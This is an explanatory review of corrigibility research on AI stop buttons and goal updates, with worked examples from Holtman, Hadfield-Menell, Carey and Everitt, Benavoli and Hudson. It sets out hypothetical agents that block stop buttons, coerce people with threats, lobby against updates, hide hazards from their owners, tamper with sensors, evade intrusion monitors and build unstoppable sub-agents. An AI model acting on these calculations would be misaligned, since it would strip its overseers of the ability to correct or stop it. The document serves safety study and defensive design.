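In Holtman's example, an agent is rewarded for making paperclips and has a stop button that switches it from "go" mode to "stop" mode. The agent may find that it could make more paperclips by threatening to kill everyone who refuses to help. People who think they can stop the agent are less likely to give in, so the threat would work better if the agent first blocked access to the button.

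Suppose that with people's help the factory would make thirty paperclips a step instead of ten. Making the threat takes one step, in which the agent makes no paperclips. The chance that people give in is 20% if they can reach the button and 80% if they can't. If they refuse, the factory goes on making ten paperclips a step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's options are worth:

- 100 for carrying on as usual
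- 0.9 × (0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100) = 126 for making the threat at once
- 0.81 × (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100) ≈ 211 for blocking the button in one step and making the threat in the next

So the agent blocks the button, though not to avoid being stopped, since it plans as if it will keep making paperclips after a press. This assumption even makes the threat more attractive, because the agent expects to lose only one step of production if people refuse. In reality, people who refused could press the button and stop it.

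The agent no longer has a reason to block the button if it predicts that people will always reach it first. A failed attempt would only delay the threat by a step, reducing the threat's value from 126 to 0.81 × 140 ≈ 113. The agent would still make the threat, but people could respond by pressing the button, and the agent would stop. If the agent can still make the threat after failing to block the button, it will try to block it whenever its chance of getting there first is above about 13%.

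Holtman advises the people and automated systems that oversee the agent to watch for such a move and press the button before it succeeds. The ceiling on expected reward may also help. If coerced workers could make eighty paperclips a step, the plan would be worth about 535, and a ceiling of 500 would stop the agent before it did anything. But that ceiling would not stop the plan worth 211.

### The second car-factory simulation

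In the first car-factory simulation, the balancing term prevented all lobbying. Holtman then extended the simulation to let people attack the factory. If they upload the electric-car function and the agent keeps building petrol cars, they try the terminal again, conclude that something is broken, and permanently disable the machines used only for petrol cars. They normally do this after three steps of unwanted production, but the agent can lobby to delay the attack.

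The real agent never provokes an attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as the new function arrives. But it calculates the balancing term by imagining a future in which it ignores the upload and keeps using the petrol-car function, and in that future people attack. The compensation is therefore smaller than it would be without the attack, and the agent can gain by delaying the upload. An ITC agent has the same motive, because the terminal in its planning world has no effect on what the agent does.

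If the agent never lobbies, it expects 20 points a step for nine steps, six before the upload and three after it. After that, it expects 10 a step from electric cars. Delaying the attack by one step adds 10 points, and each lobbying action still subtracts 2. Lobbying before the upload delays both the upload and the attack that would follow.

The table lists the agent's actions at seven levels of lobbying power. Lobbying power now applies to the attack as well as the upload. After the real upload, the agent always built electric cars.

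| Lobbying power | Real factory, before the upload | Imagined future, after the upload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Petrol cars for 6 steps | Petrol cars for 3 steps, then the attack |
| 0.3 | Petrol cars for 6 steps | Lobbying for 4 steps, petrol cars for 1, then the attack |
| 0.4 | Petrol cars for 4 steps, lobbying for 4 | Lobbying for 4 steps, petrol cars for 1, then the attack |
| 0.6 | Petrol cars for 2 steps, lobbying for 10 | Lobbying for 7 steps, petrol cars for 1, then the attack |
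| 0.8 | Petrol cars for 5 steps, lobbying for 5 | Lobbying for 14 steps, petrol cars for 1, then the attack as the run ends |
| 1.0 | Petrol cars for 6 steps | Petrol cars for 2 steps, lobbying for 16, petrol cars for 1, then the attack as the run ends |
| 5.0 | Petrol cars for 6 steps | Petrol cars, with lobbying about every fifth step and no attack |

The agent lobbied in the real factory at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 and below or at 1.0 and above. The difference is whether it has to start before the upload. Later losses count for less, so the agent puts off lobbying for as long as it can. At 0.3, it gains from delaying the attack by only two steps, which takes four lobbying actions, and it has time for these after the upload. At 0.4, it gains from delaying the attack by four steps, which takes eight actions. It doesn't have time for all eight after the upload, so it starts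 earlier. At 1.0, each action delays the attack by a full step, so the agent can wait until the attack is about to happen and then hold it off one step at a time.

*New paper*, a post announcing the design, gives the general explanation that people's use of the terminal can be correlated with other events that the agent does care about. Here the agent wants to avoid an attack, and delaying the upload helps with that. One reader of the post had a similar worry that people who find the terminal has no effect will try to fix the machine, which gives the agent a reason to avoid situations where people use the terminal. Holtman replied that this was the motive in his second simulation, and that it doesn't come from faulty learning, because it also arises in agents with nothing left to learn.

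This motive can also undermine other safety measures. Holtman suggests that designers who can edit the planning world might give the people in it powerful weapons or allies, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight. But he warns that this might make ITC more dangerous. If ITC expected people to do more damage after finding that the terminal had no effect, it would have more reason to keep them from using the terminal. He thinks ITC would be easier to combine with the opposite edit, which removes some of people's real weapons from the planning world so that the agent cannot prepare for them.

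### Does more power make the agent safer?

Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears at high lobbying power. But in Holtman's account of the model, lobbying power depends not only on the agent's intelligence but also on loopholes in any rules against lobbying and on how well people and their institutions can resist it. A mediocre agent dealing with weak institutions could therefore have high lobbying power.

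The result also depends on the agent being able to delay the attack as easily as the upload. At a power of 1.0, the agent imagines a future in which it spends 16 of the 19 steps lobbying. It leaves people alone before the upload because it expects to be able to manipulate them afterwards.

Suppose lobbying could delay the upload but not the attack, which always came three steps after the upload was due. At a power of 1.0, an agent that lobbied just before the upload would lose 2 immediately and gain 10 four steps later, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 after discounting. So it would lobby, and a more powerful agent would have even more to gain from each action.

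One toy world proves that an agent can be indifferent to the signal and still manipulate the people who send it, but it doesn't establish that stronger agents are generally safer. Even if that pattern held elsewhere, an agent that grew more capable over time might pass through the range in which it manipulates people.

Holtman hoped to find a balancing term that would reduce the lobbying further. In *New paper*, he guessed that this term would need special features added to the agent's surroundings. He was unsure whether anyone could completely remove the motive to lobby in every real case.

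### Keeping people informed

A stop button is useful only if people know when to press it. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that an agent with a reason to avoid goal updates may hide behaviour that would lead to them. ITC has no direct incentive to hide anything from the people at the terminal, but also no incentive to tell them anything.

Suppose the paperclip factory is leaking acid into a river, and warning the owners would take the time needed to make one paperclip. The agent says nothing, because it expects 100 if it stays silent and 99 if it warns them, even if the warning would make them press the stop button.

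The agent may also have reason to hide the leak if the owners could respond without using the terminal. Suppose they would call an inspector, who would limit the factory to eight paperclips a step. Letting them find out is worth 10 + 0.9 × 80 = 82. Hiding the leak, which means making one fewer paperclip in the first step, is worth 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99.

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together rule out this kind of failure:

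1. The agent is *obedient*. If people ask for a shutdown, it is certain to shut down, along with any other agents it has started.
2. The agent ensures that people are *vigilant*. They ask for a shutdown whenever they can expect to be better off with one, given how the agent really behaves and what they have been able to observe. They may also ask when it isn't necessary.
3. The agent is *cautious*, meaning, as before, that a shutdown leaves people no worse off on average than the neutral level.

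An agent that meets all three will, on average, leave people at or above the neutral level. People ask for a stop when carrying on would be worse for them than stopping, and the agent obeys. They therefore do at least as well as they would if the agent stopped, and caution ensures that stopping is good enough.

People could be vigilant without good information by always asking for a shutdown, but then the agent would never do any work. If the factory's owners know when acid is leaking, they can stop the factory on those days and run it on the others.

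If the stop reward function is well written and the equipment works, the input terminal goes some way towards making the agent obey. But the agent may already have blocked the button to make a threat more effective. It may also have started other agents, and the design doesn't ensure that they will stop too.

The terminal does nothing to ensure vigilance. It does not ensure caution either, but the penalty for losing the ability to stop, described in the previous section, can help if the stop reward function covers the right hazards.

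Carey and Everitt give an example in which the original utility-indifference design is obedient but harmful. Half the time, a person wants the system to shut down. If the system leaves the person alone, they ask for a shutdown exactly when they want one, but if it manipulates them, they sometimes don't ask. Manipulation increases the reward the system expects from its ordinary work, so the system manipulates the person and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. On average, the person ends up worse off than if the system had shut down.

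They also prove that utility indifference can produce a safe agent, but only under strong assumptions. The proof assumes, among other things, that people will stay vigilant and the agent will stay able to obey while it pursues its ordinary goal, and that shutting it down will do no harm. It therefore assumes much of what the terminal design lacks.

A designer could instead have the agent maximise reward subject to all three conditions. Carey and Everitt describe such an algorithm, but point out that vigilance and caution depend on what people value. A designer who could specify those values accurately could make them the agent's goal, and would have much less need for a stop button.

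They suggest more practical ways to help people stay vigilant, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training the agent to explain its plans' consequences, and inspecting its internal workings for signs of lying. People could use any of these alongside an input terminal.

Even the three conditions don't rule out all manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. People may still be better off with the agent running, so vigilance doesn't require them to stop it.

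### Penalties for manipulation

Designers might try to fill these gaps by subtracting points whenever the agent manipulates somebody. A penalty is easiest to apply when a sensor can detect the harm. Holtman gives the example of a mobile robot that loses points if a sensor reports a broken vase. Similarly, a camera system could report when one of the agent's robots restrains a person walking towards the terminal. He accepts that such a penalty might sometimes add protection, but he doubts that penalties could be enough on their own, because nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation.

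In the coercion example, a penalty of 1,000 for restraining anyone would probably stop the agent from using force at the button, but the agent could still lock a door or spread a rumour that the button was broken.

How well a penalty works also depends on the agent's predictions. A newly started agent may not know which of its actions will lead to a broken vase or a restrained person, so it can't reliably avoid those outcomes. But its indifference to the signal concerns only the calculations inside its compute core, and Holtman shows that a learning agent can have this indifference from the moment someone switches it on.

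Speech is especially hard to penalise correctly. Suppose the agent tells the owners that the furnace is hot and asks them to wait four steps before pressing the stop button. This is a useful warning if the furnace is hot and manipulation if it is cold, but a microphone would record the same words either way. A temperature sensor could expose this lie, but the designers would need a way to check every other claim the agent might make. They could penalise any message that affected when people pressed the button, but this would also punish honest warnings, giving the agent a reason to keep quiet about the faults that people most need to know about.

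## The physical terminal, the compute core and machines the agent builds

The agent is indifferent only to the signal inside its compute core (property S2), so it may still put the terminal's hardware to use.

### The terminal as spare parts

Suppose a controller board burns out in the paperclip factory, and output falls from ten paperclips a step to eight. Without a repair, the agent's value is now 80. The input terminal contains a board of the same type. Fetching it would take one step, during which the agent would make no paperclips, but would restore full output from the next step. That is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the agent takes the terminal apart. This disables the stop button, although the agent gains nothing from that.

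Holtman recommends ensuring that the agent always has a source of the same materials that is easier to use than the terminal. The terminal should be far from the factory, and the agent should have a steady supply of spare parts and scrap metal nearby. If the factory's store holds a spare board, and fitting it takes as long as making two paperclips, the repair is worth 6 + 90 = 96 and the agent leaves the terminal alone. The distance matters if the store runs out. A two-step trip to the terminal would still be worthwhile, at 0.81 × 100 = 81, but a three-step trip would be worth only about 73.

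These precautions affect the agent's choice only if they appear in its planning world. If the planning world omits the store, the agent may still strip the terminal. Holtman therefore suggests designing the precautions so their purpose is easy to recognise.

### Changing the count instead of making paperclips

The examples so far assume that the agent's reward depends on the paperclips themselves. In practice, the core receives only sensor readings. In one of Holtman's examples, a sensor counts the paperclips and sends the total for each step to the core's input registers (small memory cells), where the reward function reads it. The agent can raise this number by making more paperclips, by altering the sensor, or by altering the core so that the registers show a higher number. Researchers often call tampering with the sensor or the core *wireheading*.

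Tampering with the core could accidentally destroy the stop mechanism. In the planning world, the agent's commands come from the decision squares in the diagram, so they keep reaching the machines even if the core is taken apart. Holtman expects the agent to be mostly indifferent to the atoms between the input registers, where readings arrive, and the output registers, where commands leave. A robot might push some of these atoms aside to reach the input registers. The real core could then crash, or keep running without the software that responds to the stop signal.

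The agent won't always have this motive. As Holtman points out, its learning system may have concluded that no physical attack can change the core, in which case the agent sees nothing to gain from one. But an agent that understands its own hardware may consider digging up the sensor's cable and feeding in false counts. Strong encryption between the sensor and the core would prevent this, though the agent could still attack either end of the link.

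### A cap on reward and a penalty for intruding

As with the terminal, even a small chance of entering a number like 10^10000 would outweigh any amount of honest work. Holtman's first defence is to cap the reward at, say, 5,000 a step, which should be a high estimate of what the factory could ever produce. The most the agent can then expect in total, at a discount factor of 0.9, is

B = 5,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.81 × 5,000 + … = 50,000

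Like a cap on uploaded functions, this isn't enough on its own. If tampering takes one step, it is worth up to 45,000, compared with 100 for making paperclips.

The second defence is a protected zone around the core and another around the counting sensor. Burglar-alarm sensors detect any object that enters a zone, and the agent pays a penalty for every step in which they report an intrusion:

R = min(5,000, count) − 200 × B × breach

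Here *breach* is 1 while the sensors report an intrusion and 0 otherwise. If the sensors were certain to detect every intrusion, a penalty slightly larger than B would be enough. The factor of 200 is meant to deter plans that will probably go undetected. If a way to tamper has a 99% chance of escaping detection, the expected penalty is 1% of 200 × B, which is 2B, or 100,000 points. The gain is at most B, or 50,000 points, so the agent rejects the plan.

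The protection fails if the agent finds a plan with more than a 99.5% chance of escaping detection. At 99.6%, for example, the expected penalty is 40,000 points, which is less than the possible gain.

The penalty gives the agent a reason to keep everyone and everything away from the zones, because the sensors respond to any object, including a lost visitor or a falling tree. Holtman warns that a very high penalty would lead the agent to spend its resources on defences, which would be wasteful and might endanger bystanders. Even a penalty of 200 × B may be too high for this factory. A one-in-a-million chance of an accidental intrusion in each step lowers the agent's expected score by ten points a step, as much as it gains from all its paperclips.

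A tighter cap reduces this problem. In an earlier version of the design, Holtman sets the cap at twice the output he expects over the next few months. In this factory, that cap would be 20 paperclips a step.

| | Cap of 5,000 a step | Cap of 20 a step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum total reward, B | 50,000 | 200 |
| Penalty for each step of intrusion, 200 × B | 10,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Risk of accidental intrusion per step that costs as much as ten paperclips earn | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

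With the tighter cap, the same factor of 200 rules out the same plans, but the agent has much less reason to fortify the core. The disadvantage is that people have to raise the cap as the factory improves, which they can do through the input terminal. Otherwise, the agent will gain nothing from further improvements.

The physical layout can also make tampering harder. In Holtman's plan for a car factory, the core has its own building some distance from the production line, with five metres of mostly empty space around it. An intrusion triggers the penalty and alerts human guards. The agent stops trying random actions until the intrusion is over. The core also has its own emergency power supply, which lasts long enough for a safe shutdown.

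The agent could still stage a false scene in front of the counting sensor, for example with cardboard paperclips. People would have to notice the trick and upload a reward function that rules it out.

### A decoy for an agent that can fool the sensors

Holtman also proposes a *honeypot*, a button that gives the agent a large reward and then triggers a stop. The reward is larger than B. The button has its own protected zone, and the penalty for entering it is larger than the reward but smaller than the penalty for approaching the core.

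Suppose the button gives 60,000 points and entering its zone loses the agent 100,000. An agent with the 99.6% method expects 60,000 − 0.4% × 100,000 = 59,600 points from the button and at most 50,000 − 40,000 = 10,000 from the core, so it goes to the button first. The stop then takes effect before the agent can approach the core. As with the other automatic stops, the agent has no direct incentive to disable this one beforehand.

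With these numbers, the agent would press the button even if its method failed half the time, since it would still expect 10,000 points. The honeypot would reveal some methods that aren't yet good enough to threaten the core. This depends on the agent having limited resources and being unable to attack both places at once. Holtman suggests that a monitoring system could also inspect the agent's plans and raise an alarm, or stop the agent, when the predicted chance of an intrusion passes a threshold.

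### Stopping when the messages stop

If the cable to an ordinary stop button breaks, the agent may keep running. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a design that stops the agent in this case. A remote operations centre regularly sends the core a new message giving it permission to keep using its normal reward function. The centre signs each message with a private key that the agent doesn't have. If the messages stop, the core responds as if someone had pressed the stop button. People can also stop the agent by telling the centre to stop sending messages.

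A cut cable, a jammed radio link or a fire at the operations centre would therefore stop the agent. The design also makes the spare-parts problem less dangerous. The agent may still dismantle a relay station for its circuit boards, because when it plans, it doesn't count the resulting stop as a reason against doing so. But dismantling the station cuts off the messages, which stops the agent.

To keep running after people withdraw permission, the agent would have to forge the messages. It could try to break the encryption, which Holtman calls theoretically possible but very resource-intensive, or attack the centre and steal the key. The resources required matter because an indifferent agent might forge a message if it needed none to do so. Holtman considers silently disabling the button a more dangerous failure than pressing it unnecessarily, so he advises making silent disabling take as many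 resources as possible.

The design still depends on keeping the key secret and on the part of the core that checks the messages. It also depends on the people at the centre, because an agent that can frighten them into sending more messages doesn't need the key. The core has to store the stop reward function in advance, since silence can't transmit one. Any long fault in the connection will also stop the factory, so the shutdown has to be safe and cheap enough for people to tolerate false alarms.

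### The robot with pink polka dots

The penalty for intruding deters the agent only if the agent predicts that the penalty will apply. Holtman illustrates this with a thought experiment. An agent paints pink polka dots all over one of its robots and sends it into the core building to feed false production counts into the core. The tampering corrupts the core's software, so property S2 no longer holds. The corrupted software then sends commands that make the factory explode, killing several people nearby.

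The agent chooses this plan because its learning system has no data on what the alarm sensors report when a robot with pink polka dots enters the building. The system has to guess from other cases, and it guesses badly, predicting only a 0.027% chance per step that the robot will trigger the penalty. The penalty is 200 × B, so the expected loss is 0.054B per step. The robot could spend eighteen steps inside before the expected penalties exceeded the largest possible gain.

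In fact, the sensors detect the robot as soon as it enters. The learning system receives this evidence, but in Holtman's story it doesn't revise its prediction quickly enough, and the agent carries on with the plan. The penalty is large enough, but the agent acts on a false prediction.

Holtman considers this series of mistakes unlikely. Predicting that a radar sensor will notice a robot looks easier than many of the predictions a self-driving car has to make, and engineers could test the learning system on thousands of simulated robots. But prediction errors are more dangerous in planning than their frequency suggests, because an agent that compares a huge number of plans will tend to choose those whose value it overestimates. In his 2019 paper, Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect model has an incentive to exploit the model's weak points unless its designers make it discount uncertain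 predictions. Such a discount would help with the painted robot only if the learning system recognised that its prediction was uncertain.

Other failures are harder to test for. In Holtman's second example, the agent changes the factory's equipment to speed up production, without foreseeing that the change will start a runaway process and cause an explosion twenty minutes later. An agent that works directly with people is even harder to test, because people learn from the agent and change their behaviour while it learns from them.

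Holtman expects engineers to be able to lower the remaining risk but not to prove that it is zero. His proofs apply to every possible world in his mathematical model, but the model places the compute core outside the world, where nothing can damage it. A real core is safe only if the agent's predictions are good enough in situations it has never met, and nobody can test all of those situations.

He compares the problem to building a bridge. An engineer may require steel three times as strong as the calculated minimum, to allow for uncertainties that nobody can calculate exactly. The factor of three comes partly from experience and professional agreement. The five metres of empty space around the core are a similar choice, but AI engineers have much less experience to draw on, and an AI agent, unlike a bridge, can search for weaknesses that its designers overlooked.

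### Machines that keep working after the stop

Protecting the core prevents the agent from modifying it to become more intelligent, but the agent may still be able to build a sub-agent with a more powerful core. Holtman thinks the sub-agent is unlikely to have the same stop mechanisms, because the main agent builds it to earn more reward and adding them wouldn't help with that. When people press the button, the stop reward function reaches only the main agent's core, so the sub-agent carries on unless something else stops it.

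The ceiling on expected reward offers partial protection, because the main agent's forecast includes what its sub-agents will achieve. If the forecast passes the ceiling while the main agent is still building a sub-agent, it stops before finishing. If this happens after the sub-agent has started, only the main agent stops.

Holtman studied the choice between stoppable and unstoppable sub-agents in his 2019 car-factory simulations. The agent could build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that made ten petrol cars per step. One version of the sub-agent obeyed a stop signal from the main agent, and the other ignored it. Both cost the same to build. Once someone pressed the button, each new petrol car would lose the main agent 2 points, so an unstoppable line would lose it 20 points per step.

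Without the balancing term, the agent built the stoppable line because it expected to bear this loss. The balancing term cancels the loss, so adding it made the agent indifferent between the two lines. Adding the penalty for losing the ability to stop made it choose the stoppable line again. With an unstoppable line running, the best it could do under the stop function was to earn 10 points a step from electric cars and lose 20 from petrol cars, which was far below the penalty's threshold. When Holtman reduced the compensation by a tenth, the agent also avoided the unstoppable line, but it began to lobby for the button to be pressed later.

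The penalty works here because the stop function counts petrol cars. Holtman gives a counterexample in which the sub-agent makes only petrol engines. The stop function counts only complete cars, so the main agent isn't penalized for engines made after the button is pressed. It has no reason to build an engine line that can stop. Even if the line can stop, the main agent has no reason under this function to send the signal.

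### What the 2019 proof covered

Holtman nevertheless concluded in 2019 that his agent met all five requirements from Soares and colleagues, including the one about sub-agents. His proofs cover the main agent's behaviour. For sub-agents that work on part of a task, such as making engines, he argued informally that an advanced agent can't be sure what it will need in the future, so it will usually prefer sub-agents that it can stop or redirect, even if they require more resources.

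Suppose that adding a stop function to a wire-making sub-agent means the paperclip agent makes one fewer paperclip, but the function would save thirty if the factory had to change to another kind of wire. The agent will add the function if it thinks the chance of such a change is above 1 in 30. This is a plausible reason for it to build many stoppable machines, but it doesn't apply to a sub-agent whose job will never change. The main agent also controls the stop function, and may not use it when people want everything to stop.

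Holtman is more cautious in his later papers. In 2020, he listed sub-agents without a stop button among the remaining concerns. In 2021, he called the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency "still unsolved". Stopping every sub-agent is a more demanding standard than showing that the agent will usually prefer stoppable machines. The stricter standard matters because, as Soares and colleagues point out, a capable system that has created subsystems may be very hard to correct without its cooperation.

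Holtman suggested some practical measures in the 2019 paper. Society could ensure that components with built-in stop functions are the cheapest on the market, so that an agent would use them to save money. If these components also needed permission messages from the operations centre to keep running, they would stop even if the main agent sent no signal. People could also upload a reward function that rewards the main agent for shutting down a harmful sub-agent, but they would have to know that the sub-agent exists, and the main agent would have to be able to stop it.

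Designers could also penalise the agent for leaving behind any sub-agent that can't be stopped. They would then have to define, without loopholes, which machines count as the agent's creations and what it means for one to have stopped.

### Passing the property on to new agents

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, gives a formal method for ensuring what Nayebi calls "corrigible progeny", but the method relies on a strong assumption. Its main construction lets an agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, then rewards it as if it had refused even when it accepts. An extension of this construction covers *secondary agents*, meaning any sub-agents or successors the agent creates, any agents they create, and so on.

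The extension lets the agent refuse changes on behalf of all its secondary agents as well as itself. Its reward is calculated as if it had refused, so it loses nothing by building agents that people can correct. The agent also receives a penalty for any action that creates an agent people can't correct. This penalty is larger than the difference in value between the agent's best and worst actions. For example, if the paperclip agent's best action is to build an unstoppable second factory, worth 140, and its worst is worth 0, a penalty of 141 reduces the factory's value to −1, and the agent prefers any other action.

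This penalty can be much smaller than the one for approaching the core, because only the agent's own choice of action can trigger it. The agent therefore has no reason to build defences against outsiders. Hudson proves that the resulting goal makes the agent and all its secondary agents corrigible, without any loss of performance until somebody requests a change. However, the comparison is with an agent already subject to the penalty, so it leaves out any reward the forbidden sub-agents would have produced.

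The proof assumes that the designers already have a list of every action that creates an agent people can't correct. Hudson leaves defining that list to others, but suggests that for now it could consist of actions that train a neural network on a goal that doesn't keep it correctable. That would cover an agent that trains its own successor, but it could miss one that buys a finished control program or assembles a sub-agent from parts that are harmless on their own. The extension therefore solves the incentive problem only once somebody has defined what counts as creating such an agent, and Holtman found much the same definition difficult.

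## Other designs for an agent that accepts being stopped

Holtman's agent leaves its stop button alone because a press makes no difference to the reward it plans for. Other researchers have looked for different reasons an agent might accept being stopped.

### A press as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that tries to do what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. Once the agent has thought of an action, it has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

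Suppose an agent of this kind runs the paperclip factory and is considering buying a second one. It gives the purchase a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Buying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner knows which case is real and always chooses correctly, they will stop a bad purchase, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent would lose 4 by disabling the switch.

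Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, but it remains as long as the agent has any doubt. If the agent were 99% sure the purchase was good, buying at once would be worth 9.8 and waiting would be worth 9.9.

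This agent can handle a case that the agent with the one-line container could not, in which people press the button because they don't want any more paperclips. It treats the press as evidence that more paperclips would be bad. It also has a reason to keep the switch working, whereas an indifferent agent might take the switch apart for scrap.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the purchase is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

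0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. In this example, the agent waits only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the agent would be if it bought at once. If the agent were 95% sure that the purchase was good, the owner's error rate would have to be below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes ignore a poor judge. For example, they say that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

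They also study a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that this person lets an action worth U go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

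Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the person's decisions depend on how good the action is, and this gain increases with uncertainty. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random.

### When the agent has nothing to learn from the press

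An agent that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by asking a person first, and it expects a worse result from asking if the person might make a mistake. This is a serious weakness because an agent normally becomes more certain as it learns, even though it may be wrong. An agent that was certain of something false would bypass the switch as readily as one that was right.

Designers can make an agent more willing to defer by making it less certain about what people want, but an agent that knows nothing about what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between deference and usefulness.

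*The Veto Variable* points out that an agent certain of its goal may still defer to people. If it expects them to catch its mistakes in pursuing the goal, it has a reason to preserve their control. Without that expectation, even a correct goal may not protect the people who can stop it. Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of ten million people, ten of whom can overrule it. Completely ruining the lives of those ten would reduce total welfare by only about a millionth, so the agent might manipulate them for a small gain elsewhere.

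*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent can defer to a person who makes mistakes only if it represents its own uncertainty. Many machine-learning systems produce only a single best estimate. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) compared several ways of learning what a person prefers. A neural network that gave only a best estimate never deferred, while methods that approximated the uncertainty made decisions much closer to the best possible ones.

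The usual way of collecting preferences can make people look more error-prone than they are. Companies often train language models on data from people who have to choose the better of two answers. Someone torn between a cheap plan and a safe one may choose differently on different days, and the agent would treat the inconsistency as error. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say they can't rank the two options.

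The agent may also have another way to learn what the owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as a limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the only evidence the agent can get. Suppose the owner is wrong 20% of the time, so that waiting is worth 6 − 2 = 4. Suppose also that the agent could disable the switch and then read the owner's private letters, which would give it the right answer 95% of the time. This plan would be worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, which is more than waiting, so the agent would disable the switch to find out what the owner wants.

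The agent also has to lose little by asking. In the original example, waiting is worth 4 more than buying at once, so the agent won't ask if the delay loses it more than 4.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. In their main example, an agent has a program for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the program is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values for both of them:

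| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because +3 and −5 average −1. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because −1 and +5 average +2. The overall average is 1.

The pair can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. They refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average, and the overall average rises to 1.75. So even an agent that shares a perfectly rational person's goal may bypass the off switch. This benefits people in this game, but only because the agent is right about the values in the table.

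Giving the person more information can make the agent ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one of its two kinds of code without asking.

Garber and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by always deferring if it can report everything it has observed. If the agent in the first example could say which code it had, always asking would be worth 2. But a limited improvement in communication can make an agent defer less, and a capable agent may observe far more than anyone has time to hear.

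Benavoli and colleagues reply that the difficulty arises when an agent learns people's tastes but forms its own beliefs about the world. The agent and the people can then disagree about what to do even though they want the same things. The researchers leave the solution to later work, and they also leave open what happens if an agent doesn't update its beliefs as the theory requires, or chooses not to update them when people tell it what they prefer.

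The off-switch agent meets the first two requirements from Soares and colleagues, obeying the switch and having no reason to disable it, as long as it is uncertain enough and has a good enough judge. With a faultless judge, it also meets the third, having no reason to switch itself off. The model doesn't address the fourth because it contains no other agents. The fifth, doing useful work, requires an agent that already aims at what people value, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Holtman's agent can accept a stop whatever reward function is uploaded.

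### Giving the stop command strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose scoring obedience separately from the task. Each outcome gets two numbers. The first is 1 if the agent obeys the person's command to shut down or keep running, and 0 otherwise. The second is the value of the agent's work. The agent compares outcomes by the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

If the owner tells the paperclip agent to shut down, shutting down scores (1, 0) and carrying on scores (0, 100), so it shuts down. If the owner tells it to keep running, carrying on scores (1, 100) and shutting down scores (0, 0), so it carries on.

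A large bonus for obedience would be less reliable than a separate score for it. If obeying earned 1,000 points and each task earned 10, the agent would disobey if that let it finish 101 more tasks. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the agent couldn't choose between tasks, since infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20. Keeping the two scores separate avoids both problems.

In the proposal's model, the person gives the command before the agent chooses. If an agent with these scores could influence the command, it would prefer an order to keep running, worth (1, 100), to an order to shut down, worth (1, 0). It would obey an order to stop but have a reason to talk people out of giving one, so it would fail the second requirement.

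Strict priority also lets small risks to the top goal outweigh every lower one. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a rule to shut down when told is clearer and its consequences are easier to model. But the cable that carries the command might fail. If inspecting it reduced that risk even slightly, the paperclip agent could spend every step inspecting the cable instead of making paperclips.

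### Paying the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* starts from almost any ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, and changes how the agent earns its reward. The method works as follows:

1. Give the agent two versions of every action. One refuses any authorised update that arrives during the action, and the other accepts it. Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action, predict the total discounted reward the agent would earn under its original goal if it refused updates and went on pursuing that goal.
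3. Pay the agent this predicted total for choosing the action, whichever version it chooses. Pay before the action takes effect.
4. Add a bonus for choosing the accepting version.
5. Set the agent's own discount factor to 0, so that it considers only this payment. The agent still plans ahead, because the predicted total covers the future.

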